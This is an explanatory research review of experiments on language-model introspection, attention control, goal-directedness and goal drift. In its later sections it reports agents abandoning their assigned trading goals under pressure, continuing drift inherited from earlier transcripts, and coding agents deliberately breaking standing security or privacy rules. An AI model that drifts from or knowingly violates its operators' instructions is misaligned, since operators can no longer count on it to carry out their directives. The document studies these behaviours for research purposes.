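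About two thirds of the way through its layers, Claude Opus 4.1 represents aquariums strongly when told to think about them, particularly on certain tokens. When told not to, it represents them much more weakly, but still slightly above zero. The results vary a lot with the sentence and the word. In 16 randomly chosen examples, the representation often came in spikes with no obvious pattern. In most of the models Lindsey tested, the representation was above the baseline both when the model was told to think about the word and when it was told not to.

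Incentives have almost the same effect as instructions. Lindsey replaced "think about aquariums" with "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", and replaced the instruction not to think about them with a negative incentive. The gap between the two conditions was very similar to the gap with direct instructions.

The prompts in the two conditions differ in wording, so the gap could come from the word "don't" rather than from following an instruction. Lindsey therefore tested affirmative and negative sentences that mention the target word but don't ask for anything, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". In another version, the reward depended on whether the researcher, rather than the model, thought about aquariums. The gaps were much smaller or disappeared, so the effect depends on the request or incentive being addressed to the model.

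Lindsey proposes a mechanism in which attention produces the change in priority and the model never needs to observe its own state. Some attention heads probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a little of "aquariums" forward to every later position. An instruction to think about the word could tag some tokens, through a direction in their keys, so that these heads attend to them more and carry more of the word forward. Lindsey suspects that models developed this to handle requests to talk about a topic.

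### Older models and silent thoughts

The gap between thinking and not thinking was typically larger in the earlier, less capable models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they had better control. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline at the final layer, where it can affect the next token. In Opus 4.1, it had returned to baseline by that layer. Lindsey describes the first pattern as a "motor impulse" and the second as silent. The older models may therefore partly have been preparing to say "aquariums", rather than only thinking about them while writing something else.

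It isn't clear why the word fades in the newer models. They might suppress it to keep it out of the answer. Lindsey also suggests that they may just predict the next word of the sentence with more confidence, so that the signal for that next word outweighs everything else in the last layers.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback experiments, researchers record a person's brain activity, reduce it to a single score and show them the score. The person then tries to change it, for instance by imagining a friendly spider to lower a fear score. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*.

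They take sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence they average the model's activations at one layer over the tokens and project the average onto a chosen direction $w$:

$$s = w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad \text{label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the cut-off $c$ is 1.5. A sentence whose activations average to $(1, 2, 0)$ scores 2.2 and gets label 1, while one that averages to $(2, -1, 3)$ scores 0.4 and gets label 0. The model sees only the sentences and their labels, up to 256 pairs, and never sees $w$. It then does one of three tasks:

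- In the reporting task, it predicts the label of a new sentence.
- In explicit control, it writes a new sentence that should earn a requested label.
- In implicit control, the experimenter supplies the sentence, and the model has to shift its activations toward the requested label while processing it.

Li and colleagues chose two kinds of direction. The first is a single direction, found by logistic regression, that best separates the moral sentences from the immoral ones, so it has a clear meaning. The second kind are principal components, numbered in decreasing order of the variation they capture, and most of them have little or nothing to do with morality.

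In the reporting task, Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the morality direction fastest and reported it most accurately. It was less accurate on the principal components, especially the later ones, but could still report them to a substantial degree. Its accuracy stayed well below that of an ideal observer, a theoretical upper limit on the task.

For control, the researchers compared the scores the model produced when aiming for label 1 with those it produced when aiming for label 0:

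$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_0)/2}$$

This is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a sentence aimed at label 1 outscores one aimed at label 0 about 76% of the time when $d$ is 1, and about 98% of the time when $d$ is 3.

In explicit control, the effect grew with the number of examples. It was largest for the morality direction, and larger for early components, such as the second, than for late ones, such as the 512th. From the reporting results, Li and colleagues infer that the directions a model can report form a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the model's activations, which have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. The exact size of this space is uncertain because the researchers tested only a few directions, all from one dataset about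 morality.

### Control of activations or control of meaning?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel dispute that these results involve access to internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they found that classifiers given only the input match the models' predictions. When the labels came from arbitrary directions, accuracy fell to near chance. The model may therefore be learning what the sentences with label 1 have in common, which anyone could do by reading them.

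The two sets of results are compatible because early principal components capture large differences between the sentences, perhaps in topic or style, while random directions usually don't correspond to any such difference. A model can learn one of these differences from examples even if nobody has a name for it. On this reading, the metacognitive space is the set of directions that track something visible in the text.

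The objection is even stronger for explicit control. Once a model has learned that label 1 goes with immoral behaviour, it can control its activations just by writing about immoral behaviour.

One of Li and colleagues' own findings supports this. They measured how much each prompt moved the activations along directions other than its target. For early principal components, prompts that targeted a component usually moved the activations along it less than prompts that targeted something else. If the model could control a specific direction, the prompts for that direction should have worked best. The comparison slightly favours the other prompts, because the researchers counted off-target movement in either direction, but the result still looks more like a broad change of subject than precise control.

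Implicit control is the better test, because the model can't choose its words. But Lindsey points out that the instruction still asks for output that resembles the examples. The activations might shift because the model is preparing to write such a sentence, even though that sentence is then replaced with someone else's. He says his own test has a similar weakness, which he tried to reduce by making clear that the model didn't need to write anything about the word.

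### Reading what the model holds in mind

A stronger test would be to ask the model to produce content that the prompt doesn't contain. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) do this with Claude models from the 4.5 generation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, and Lindsey supervised the study, so it isn't independent of his earlier one.

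They read the activations with a refinement of the logit lens, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens. The logit lens treats a middle layer as though it were the last one. The J-lens first estimates what a small change at layer $\ell$ does to the final activations at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

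The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction. An activation's *J-space* component is the part that a few of these directions, typically up to 25, can reproduce.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens ranks "orange" first across a range of layers, then shows the rest of the word in the last few layers. When the model is told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the same sentence, the J-lens shows "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. Neither number word appears in the prompt or the output, so the model can't simply be copying them from the instruction.

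Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with many categories and sums, and with a third task in which the model silently counts the characters in a line. Without an instruction about the target, it almost never appeared. When the model was told to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. When the model was told to ignore the target, it appeared at a rate between these two.

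The increase with size and Lindsey's larger gaps in weaker models come from different measures, so they may not conflict. For categories and sums, Gurnee and colleagues count a trial if the target ranks first at any layer and any position, whereas Lindsey averages over tokens. Suppose one model has a similarity of 0.05 to the concept on each of ten tokens, and another has 0.3 on one token and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average (0.05 against 0.03), but only the second would pass a test that requires 0.2 on at least one token. Larger models might have sharper spikes, but nobody has checked whether this explains the difference.

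Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. So for simple concepts, much of what looks like deliberately holding a thought may come from having read the word. The reduction in activation when the model is told to "ignore" a concept is better evidence of control, because that prompt mentions the concept too. The sums are also less open to this objection, because the model has to work out the answers.

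### Trying not to think of something

Telling a model to ignore a concept makes the concept more active than giving no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect in people, who think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to. Telling the model "Don't think about X" leaves the concept more active than telling it to ignore X.

The model may fail to follow an instruction to have no trace of a concept because it has to represent the concept to keep it out of its answer. In a related task, the model needed the J-lens directions in its earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, though not to name it.

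The researchers then examined what else appears when suppression fails. They told Sonnet 4.5 and its base model not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept still appeared in nearly every trial. The table shows how often two other kinds of word reached the top five at some point in the sentence.

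| Model and instruction | Words beginning with "fail" | "Damn" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Post-trained, "don't think" | 93% | 82% |
| Base, "don't think" | 17% | 30% |
| Either model, "think" | 0% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of metacognition, in which the post-trained model registers that it has failed. They add that they haven't shown the failure causes these words to appear. Suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The instruction itself might bring up the idea of failing, since texts about trying not to think of something usually describe people failing.

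An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the instruction and removing the bridge from the model's activations. "Damn" should then disappear if it is a response to the failure, but stay if it is a response to the instruction.

### Competing for limited space

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain has a shared store of limited capacity, whose contents are available to many specialised processes at once and to speech. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on this claim from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led to some of the changes made during the study.

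This study is more relevant to selective priority than the aquarium test is, because it shows a limit on capacity. At a typical position, about 25 J-lens directions are active above chance, and the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of them are present in the J-space at any point, however long the list gets. Words from one category can stay active together, but if a list of animals turns into a list of colours, the colours quickly displace the animals. The model can hold two concepts at once when told to, but it has trouble doing a multi-step sum while holding another concept.

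The task also determines what appears in the J-lens. In one experiment, the model reads a passage with lines of roughly equal length. If it only has to continue the passage, it breaks its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-lens. If it has to say how long a line is, numbers appear at 20 positions.

The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the matching one in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65, but its line breaks stayed where they were. So the model uses line length in both tasks, and a question about the length brings it into the J-space, where the answer depends on it. Nobody had told the model to think about numbers. The researchers also report that instructions like those in the copying task don't change how the model represents a passage outside the J-space.

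A model seems able to hold on request largely the same concepts it can report. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space component, which carries only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another item. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. In a version of the injected-thought test, the J-space component again produced most of the correct names. But the researchers had prefilled the model's claim to detect a thought, so this result shows what supports naming a thought, not detecting one.

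### A model of one's own attention

A system can direct its attention without representing that it is doing so. But the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes in his attention schema theory that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, much as it controls an arm using a rough model of the arm. He also proposes that when people say they are conscious of something, they are reporting what this model of attention contains. The claim about control can be tested in a language model without settling anything about consciousness.

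A transformer with an attention schema would need an internal signal that represents which content has priority, separately from the content itself. The signal should be simplified, so that it sometimes gets the model's real priorities wrong. And the model should use it for control. Let $r$ be how strongly the model represents "orange", $r^*$ the strength that the task calls for, and $\hat{r}$ the model's own estimate of $r$. A simple controller would be

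$$r' = r + k(r^* - \hat{r})$$

where $k$ sets how much of the apparent error it corrects. Suppose $r^* = 10$ and $k = 0.75$. If an experimenter weakens "orange" to 6 and the estimate follows, the model brings it back to 9. Many kinds of automatic repair could do that too. The more telling test is to leave "orange" at 10 and lower only the estimate to 6. A model that relies on the estimate would then overshoot to 13, whereas one without a schema would have no reason to change anything.

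The evidence so far mostly concerns the first requirement. When Sonnet 4.5 concentrates on citrus fruits, the J-lens shows "orange" and, at earlier layers, words such as "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". Gurnee and colleagues say this fits attention schema theory, since the model seems to represent the mental act before its content. But the prompt told the model to concentrate, so these words may only reflect its reading of the instruction. A control, modelled on Lindsey's prompt about what the researcher thinks, would be to tell the model that the user is concentrating on citrus fruits. If "focused" appeared just as strongly then, it would not be a description of the model's own processing.

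The second piece of evidence comes from asking models to narrate their stream of consciousness. "Thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the position and layer combinations examined, and "feeling" at 17%. Removing the strongest J-space content made the narration sound detached and mechanical. It had the same effect when the models described another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support talk about experience in general, which falls short of modeling the system's own attention.

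In one experiment, something like self-monitoring also appeared without control. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between values, such as animal welfare and cheaper food, and prefilled its answers with the option it normally rejects. Immediately after the prefill, the word "BUT" was strongly active in the J-lens, far more than in the base model or when the prefilled option matched the model's preference. Yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the prefilled option rather than the one it normally prefers.

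No published experiment appears to have changed a model's estimate of its own attention without changing the attention itself. Finding where in the model to intervene will be hard, because a schema that controls attention would have to act on the mechanism that lets content into the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues have not identified that mechanism.

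## Whether the adjustment is goal-directed

Behaviour is goal-directed, roughly, if it keeps tending toward an outcome because it adapts when obstacles or circumstances change. Llama-3.3-70B appeared to be trying to answer the question when it broke off its account of body positions and returned to probability. Returning is not enough to show that it had a goal, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the same spot whenever someone pushes it. The answer depends on what counts as adapting, and the standard definitions differ even on whether a thermostat is goal-directed.

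### Feedback, prediction and adaptation

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose in a way that applies equally to animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward some final condition, and they admit that this is vague. To make it more precise they add negative feedback, in which the gap between the current state and the goal controls what the system does next. A torpedo that homes in on its target works this way. A clock doesn't, because its movement is orderly but leads to no final condition. The simplest rule of this kind is

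$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k(g - x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current state, $g$ is the goal and $k$ is how strongly the system corrects. If the goal is 20 degrees, the room is at 16 and $k = 0.5$, the temperature goes to 18, 19 and 19.5. With $k = 2.5$ it goes to 26, 11 and 33.5, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe machines that fail like this, and compare them to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings ever more widely as they lift a glass. So a system can be purposeful in this sense and still miss its goal. A thermostat is purposeful too, since the gap between the room and the set temperature determines whether the heater runs.

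*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* as the view that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We can predict a thermostat equally well with "it wants the room at 20 degrees" or "it switches on below 20 degrees", so ascribing a goal to it adds little. The stance is more useful for a system whose workings are too complicated to follow, such as a language model.

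*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard than either of these. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. Going right therefore gets it the cheese with probability

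$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The numbers swap, and going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the ice and starts going left was choosing its direction for the result. A mouse that keeps going right may only have had a habit that used to work.

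A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training.

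A language model's weights are fixed after training, but its behaviour can change within a conversation. If a user says that the "save" tool now deletes files, a capable model will probably stop using it to save. Researchers therefore need to test case by case whether a language model adapts in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

### Measuring degrees of it

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For one choice among $n$ actions, the score is

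$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\beta(\text{action})\right] - \log\frac{1}{n}$$

Here $p_\beta$ predicts that the system favours actions that serve the goal, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time scores $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$. One that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly would also score 0.69, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

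As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the measure gives a system that always makes the worst choice the same score as one that always makes the best, because both are equally unlikely to be behaving at random. To apply this to steering resistance, we can treat each steered response from Llama as one choice between restarting and carrying on. Llama restarts in 7.4% of them. If restarting always serves the goal, the score is 0.43, which is higher than the first mouse's, but only because Llama nearly always fails to restart. With the sign correction that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, the score becomes −0.43. That is too harsh, since some first attempts are good and need no restart, but it shows how far the typical steered response is from successfully pursuing the task.

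Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R$ is performance on the task, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model choosing at random would build a 15 cm tower, the model making full use of its abilities would build a 19 cm tower, and it actually builds an 18 cm tower. Its score is 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

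In spring 2025, researchers estimated the abilities of eight models by testing them separately on the parts of each task, such as judging the height of a block from noisy measurements. Most of the models scored below 1, the score for making full use of those abilities, on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, then went ahead without doing so.

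One of their tests comes close to testing steering resistance. The model builds a tower of 15 blocks, the tower falls at a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

It is unclear how to apply this measure to a steered model. A poor answer may deserve a high score if steering has reduced what the model can do, because it may be the model's best effort, but it deserves a low score if the model still has the ability and fails to use it. Llama sometimes recovers, which suggests that some ability remains but doesn't show how much.

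*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. It criticises the definition by MacDermott and colleagues, as well as attempts to find goals inside a model. The thermostat example partly supports this argument, because the thermostat's score depends on which definition we pick. But each definition also leads to predictions about what a system will do when something changes, and we can check them.

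### Target, error and route

The table applies the same three questions to a thermostat, to the silent self-repair described earlier, and to Llama's restarts.

| System | What the target would be | What registers the error | What happens when a route is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The set temperature | A temperature sensor | Keeps switching a broken heater |
| Silent self-repair | The usual score of the top answer | Nothing that anyone has identified | A later layer sometimes contributes more |
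| Steered Llama that restarts | An answer to the request | The off-topic text, and perhaps internal traces | Starts again, with mixed success |

Silent self-repair is the hardest of the three to describe as goal-directed, although it looks the most flexible because another part of the network can take over from a missing one. The score of the top answer doesn't exist until the last layer has finished, so it can't guide the layers that restore it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a snake that strikes too fast for any signal from the frog to correct its path, and a model computing one token is in a similar position. Later layers read what earlier ones have added, so they could respond to a missing contribution, but part of the repair comes from a simple change in scale.

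Self-repair also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, at least within a single token. If someone reversed the sign of the repairing layer's output, the layer would still compute the same thing and make the damage worse, unless the model was retrained.

The restarts involve feedback because Llama processes its own off-topic text, which alone can trigger a restart. If the target is an answer to the request, Llama meets the 1943 definition about as well as a thermostat does.

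It is less clear that Llama changes its approach. A restart is a second attempt at the same thing. If the vector keeps spoiling explanations in prose, a different approach might be a worked equation or a one-line answer, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test for this.

Language models can take a detour to reach a goal in simpler settings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through grid mazes one step at a time (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

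They then removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. So part of what looks like planning may be a tendency to collect keys. The maze with the door couldn't have revealed this, because the habit and the goal lead to the same moves there.

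Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. There is no such internal evidence for Llama's restarts.

### The argument from resistance

The case for calling steering resistance goal-directed goes as follows:

1. The model has a target, which is to answer the user's request.
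2. The steering vector keeps pushing it away from that target.
3. The model registers that its answer has gone wrong.
4. It changes what it writes, and this brings the answer closer to the target.
5. A system that registers departures from a target and reduces them is pursuing a goal.
6. So a model that resists steering is pursuing a goal.

The push is largely undisputed because the experimenters control it. The model also detects the error in a weak sense, since it responds to off-topic text, but it could do this without representing its answer as wrong.

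About half of the restarts improve the answer, so the claim that the change brings the answer closer to the target is true of only some restarts. A controller can be imperfect, as the overshooting heater shows. But if half of a thermostat's corrections didn't bring the temperature closer to its setting, we would want to check what was triggering them, and the same is true of the restarts.

The target is harder to establish. Unsteered Llama answers these requests well, so something in it reliably produces answers. But "answer the request" and "write what would normally come next in this conversation" describe the same behaviour in almost every ordinary case. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them, just as the maze with the door doesn't distinguish between reaching the goal and collecting keys.

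The premise about what counts as pursuing a goal is a matter of definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues would accept it, because they define purpose as reducing the gap to a goal. Kenton and colleagues would want to know whether the model would stop restarting if doing so no longer helped.

### Does the text explain it away?

A sceptic can accept most of this and reply that the model is only continuing text. Its training data contains people who drift off topic, apologise and start again. Once an answer about probability has turned into instructions for standing with one's feet together, "Wait, I made a mistake!" is a likely next sentence, and a correct explanation is likely to follow.

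This reply fits the evidence well. It explains why supplied text triggers restarts, and why instructions and training made them more common but no more successful. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the instruction may simply make restart phrases more likely. They also point out that Llama-3.3-70B, unlike the reasoning models known for such "aha moments", was not trained to correct itself. It might still have learned to do so from examples of self-correction in ordinary text.

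Explaining the behaviour as text prediction doesn't by itself show that it lacks a goal. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a circuit. This fully explains how the thermostat works, but the thermostat still regulates the temperature. Similarly, a language model could pursue a goal by predicting text. If its continuations brought the answer back on course after many different disturbances, using whatever means worked, the behaviour would be goal-directed even though text prediction explained it.

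If the model is reproducing only the form of a correction, the adjustment is not goal-directed. The model would then write "Wait" wherever people typically write it, whether or not this helped with the task. Suppose a user asks for a comic lecture in which a professor keeps digressing into body positions. A model that pursues the user's request should let the professor digress, while one that reacts to a sudden change of subject might interrupt with an apology. A fair test would keep the off-topic passage the same and change only whether the request calls for it.

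The existing evidence favours the view that models reproduce the form of self-correction rather than pursue a goal, mainly because restarting more often has never come with better restarts. This evidence isn't decisive, since a model could pursue the task and still fail while the steering vector is active. The partly unexplained recovery after a correction isn't decisive either, because it could result from the selection of successful corrections.

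### Keeping a goal and changing one

Even if Llama's return to the topic of probability is goal-directed, the user set the goal. Llama would then be like a thermostat that holds a room at the 20 degrees it was set to. A model would redirect itself in a different sense if it replaced its own goal, as a thermostat would if it turned its own dial to 23. Steering resistance doesn't show that models do this.

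A steering vector can disturb a model's answer or change the model's goal. Most of McKenzie and colleagues' vectors do the first, because they are unrelated to the task. A vector against a model's own preference might instead change that preference. A perfectly goal-directed model would then pursue the new preference without resistance, so a lack of resistance to such a vector wouldn't prove that the model has no goals.

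The best place to look for changes of goal is research on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. A changed objective isn't always a fault; an army planner, for example, should change priorities when new intelligence arrives. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that no agreed criterion yet separates such adaptation from drift.

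### The stock-trading experiment

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made a language model the portfolio manager of a fictional firm. In the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the model couldn't satisfy both.

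In one experiment, the agent traded for 30 simulated quarters while it received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change goals. In another, it had to pursue profit, notice when the firm had reached a set value, and then return to reducing emissions.

The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

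Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal. If that share is 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, drift is 0.2. They also measured drift through inaction after a change of goal, which is the agent's failure to sell the stocks that served the temporary goal.

| Model | Told to seek profit, under pressure to cut emissions | Told to return to cutting emissions after a temporary profit goal |
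|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Almost none, even after 64 quarters |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mainly a failure to sell old stocks |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after 16 quarters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst in the first experiment and the best in the second, probably in large part because the prompts were worded differently. The scores in the first column come from a prompt that only stated the goal. When the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, drift under pressure nearly disappeared, and the second experiment always used this stronger kind of prompt. Some of the drift in the first column may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction, since a human manager told only that the firm wants profits might also reconsider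 after a series of emails from worried stakeholders.

When the goal was to cut emissions and the pressure favoured profit, drift under the weaker prompt was only 0.25 to 0.37. Arike and colleagues can't say whether the models prefer low emissions or whether the messages favouring profit were less persuasive.

They also looked for the cause of drift after a temporary goal. To test whether the instruction had become too distant in the text, they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns.

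The second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, and the scoring counts this as drift. The agent has stopped working, but it hasn't necessarily adopted a new goal. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

### Newer agents and inherited drift

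Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and the stronger kind of prompt. Their score depends on what the agent holds at the time, so it can return to zero:

$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ and $B_{\text{other}}$ are the amounts invested for and against the assigned goal. An agent with three quarters of its money in the right stocks and one quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25.

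Under pressure alone, every newer model stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In a third experiment, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions.

| Model | After taking over the drifted run | After the edit to its system prompt |
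|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but follows it imperfectly | Usually adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but follows it imperfectly | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
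| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept the old goal after the edit. Each result comes from about ten runs, and many models varied a lot between runs, so small differences between models mean little.

Qwen abandons its assigned goal when the transcript shows another agent abandoning it, and keeps pursuing its old goal when the transcript shows Qwen pursuing that one. A single tendency to continue whatever behavior the transcript shows would explain both failures, while a strong commitment to its goal would explain only the second. The inherited run is also a long prefill, so a model that could tell that someone else had made the earlier trades would have a good reason not to continue them.

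A strong tendency to obey the system prompt over the user doesn't explain the differences either. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user message asked for low emissions, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen followed it the next most often, although it was one of the models that drifted most after a takeover.

In a variant with a temporary goal, most models recognised when the goal had changed back to profit and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell their old low-emission stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including what it already held. Keeping the stocks could equally be a failure to carry out a goal the model still has. Results from a simulated emergency room, where the agent ranked patients, suggest that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the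 setting.

### Drift toward values the model already holds

Copying can't easily explain the results of *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row, with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier security check instead of repeating it. The researchers then used comments in the code to argue for the other value. They counted how often the agent's code broke the rule, over ten runs for each condition.

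GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule that favoured speed over security. Under pressure from the comments it broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it broke it every time. It rarely drifted from security toward speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy when their rule favoured useful data, but hardly drifted at all when it favoured privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy, and it told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

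If these agents were just forgetting the rule, they should forget it about as often whichever value it favoured. Another language model also checked whether the violations were deliberate. It found that as GPT-5 mini moved from speed to security, openly planned violations rose from none to 100% by the ninth task. It didn't confirm that the violations that appeared without any pressure under a rule favouring convenience over security were deliberate, so those were probably mistakes.

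Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values more strongly than others. That is plausible, but the comments pushing one way differed from those pushing the other and may not have been equally persuasive. One privacy comment claimed that auditors had found a critical problem and that the legal department expected large fines. An agent could believe this and conclude that its employer no longer wanted the old rule followed. It would then be trying to do what its employer wants, but acting on false information.

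### Adjustment or a lost instruction?

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose its objective. In *commitment drift*, the intention is missing from later contexts. In *binding drift*, the goal and the object it concerns are both still present, but the model loses the connection between them. Context compaction, in which software condenses an agent's history to save space, can cause commitment drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes compaction as one way an objective silently shifts.

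The stock-trading agents, by contrast, still had their instruction in the system prompt, and many of the newer models identified it correctly but didn't fully act on it. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the hardest runs. Among the older models, GPT-4o mini named something other than its assigned goal in a large majority of these runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But GPT-4o mini could see its own trades in the transcript, so its answer may have been based on those trades rather than on a goal that guided them.

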